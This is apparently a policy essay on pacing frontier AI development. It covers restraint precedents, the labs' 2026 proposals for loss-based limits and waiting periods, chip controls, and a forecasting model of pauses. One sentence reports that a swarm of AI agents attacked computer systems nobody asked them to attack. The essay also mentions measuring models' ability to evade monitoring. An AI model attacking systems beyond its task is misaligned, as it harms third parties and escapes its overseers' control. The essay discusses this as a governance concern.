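| Nuclear power | Regulation, public opposition and rising costs | Fairly well, since it was profitable and strategic, but some countries kept building |
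| Biological weapons | An international treaty of 1972 | As a warning, since the Soviet Union secretly ran a large programme in breach of it |

These cases are good evidence against the third meaning of inevitable. Strep A killed hundreds of thousands of people a year, yet one agency's rule stood for decades despite the demand for a vaccine. Restraint may work more often than the list suggests, because people rarely hear about technologies that nobody developed.

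The cases are much weaker evidence that anyone could prevent strong AI permanently. In most of them, those who held back gave up little profit or military advantage, whereas AI companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year. Biologists resumed work on recombinant DNA within about two years, under new rules, and a large industry grew from it. Their pause is the closest precedent for the companies' 2026 proposals, which also seek a delay to allow time for safety work.

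Grace's argument also applies to the competing states McGinnis describes. A state gains from winning a race only if it can control what it builds. If its leaders believed that the first strong AI would probably destroy everyone, including its makers, they would have no reason to want to be first.

### The companies' proposals

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI models. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying their dangers. By 2026, AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

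His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support, because competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

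In OpenAI's proposal of 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes his proposal for limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by finding a successor to the programs that read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

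That range was not far away. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Going from there to the range takes five or six months at the rate Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, compared with about three years at the earlier rate.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss, which 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out:

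- Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit could stop the weaker of two models first. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3.
- A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.
- Developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions.

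Kaplan would also track a model's abilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

A further problem, raised by Davidmanheim, is that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 910. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.91 and 0.70, and only the second appears to have reached OpenAI's range. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside body could easily supply a shared test text.

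Larsen and colleagues are more worried about cheating. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite loss, because it would assign zero probability to any word containing that letter. Auditors would spot this trick, but subtler ones could be hard to tell from ordinary changes in method. The researchers still support the limit as a first standard that others could improve.

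### What was in force by December 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and pace development generally. But he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He therefore accepts most of McGinnis's argument against a ban but rejects the idea that nobody can slow AI down.

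Anthropic also took some steps on its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposed that the law set a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a new model came every two months and all work stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about a quarter, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would make it two to two and a half times as long. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working.

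OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, according to an essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that The Rupture Brief describes. The essay names no outside body that could verify the pause.

Altman hoped developers would agree to common limits. Mowshowitz quotes him linking the idea to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers had agreed to set safety standards. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Karpf also writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable.

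The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Superintelligence is more advanced than strong AI, but the pause and the precursor rules could stop strong AI as well.

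The bill had not become law by early December. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal AI legislation had largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats took control of both chambers in January. President Trump had dismissed calls for regulation, so he might still veto a bill.

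The two companies' voluntary delays of a few weeks suggest that competition leaves companies some choice. The delays also fit Sutton's account quite well, because neither company offered to stop for long while its rivals continued, which is why both asked for common rules.

### Chips as a means of delay

McGinnis's idea that AI could be developed in a garage has held up worse than the rest of his argument. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get about 40% of that in training. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 32,000 of these chips working for three months. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts, as much as a small city.

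Governments can find a building like that from its power supply, its construction permits and satellite images. A handful of governments could also restrict the supply of chips to it, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced lithography machines and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips. The United States already limits exports of advanced chips to China. Amodei wants to keep those limits while seeking an agreement with China.

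Dependence on hardware therefore weakens Sutton's second reason. His case for steady progress is that AI needs enormous amounts of computation, but that need limits how many actors can build the most advanced systems. In the formula above, it lowers n from the hundreds towards five. Export controls also give the United States and its allies more room to slow down without losing their lead, although they encourage China to develop its own chip industry.

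A limit on training compute would slow the growth of effective compute, since only algorithmic efficiency could still increase it. If efficiency triples each year, a thousandfold increase would take 6.3 years instead of the 2.9 years it takes when all three trends continue. It would take longer still if the limit also covered the compute researchers use for experiments.

Limited compute holds back strong AI less as methods improve, because a given ability needs less compute every year. The next table assumes that efficiency triples every year and that chips do not improve.

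| Years from now | H100 chips needed for the same result in three months |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 130 |
| 9.4 | 1 |

After five years, a small company could do what takes a large data centre today. It might take longer, since some of the best methods save much less compute in small runs than in large ones. Better chips would shorten the time.

Some evidence suggests that compute limits already miss important models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, in many cases far fewer. These included models that were the most capable of their time. President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, had set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations.

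Such thresholds also measure the wrong thing more often than they used to. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now gain a great deal from reasoning training, distillation and synthetic training data, which the rules often fail to count. Caputo (2025) had warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this shift would make laws based on the scale of pretraining less effective.

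A limit on loss or measured ability avoids part of the problem, because it stays the same however efficient training becomes. But inspectors need access to a company's models to measure loss, whereas they can count chips from outside. Chip controls are therefore most useful for keeping the number of developers small, so that inspectors have few companies to watch. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies also publish how they divide their compute, how much of their AI research AI performs, and how well they oversee its actions.

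### Putting policy into a forecast

A two-year pause might delay strong AI by less than two years. Larsen and colleagues point out that researchers would keep finding better algorithms that they were not allowed to use, and call these unused gains an overhang. When the pause ended, or if one company broke it, the overhang could produce very fast progress.

Suppose that strong AI is R years of normal progress away when a pause of D years begins. During the pause, unused progress builds up at a fraction u of the normal rate, and developers apply all of it as soon as the pause ends. Strong AI then arrives after

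max(D, R + (1 − u) × D)

years.

| Years to strong AI without a pause (R) | Unused progress (u) | Arrival with a two-year pause | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 5.4 years | 5 months |
| 5 | 0.2 | 6.6 years | 19 months |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 years | 12 months |

A pause that does not restrict research or chip production has a high u, so it delays strong AI very little if strong AI is distant, but much more if it is close. Larsen and colleagues therefore want to restrict the search for better pretraining algorithms as well. They also think a delay can be worthwhile despite the overhang, because it gives safety researchers more time before the most dangerous systems exist.

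A forecaster also has to estimate how likely such limits are. The chance that governments act probably depends on how fast AI is advancing, since alarming progress prompts them to act. For example, a forecaster might think that strong AI will become technically possible in either 2030 or 2040, with equal probability, and that governments would impose a three-year delay with a probability of 60% in the 2030 case and 10% in the 2040 case.

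The chance of strong AI by the end of 2031 is then 20%, compared with 50% if nobody intervenes. A forecaster who used the average chance of a delay, 35%, in both cases would get 33%. Limits of this kind lower the probability of the earliest dates the most and hardly affect the chance of strong AI by the end of the century.
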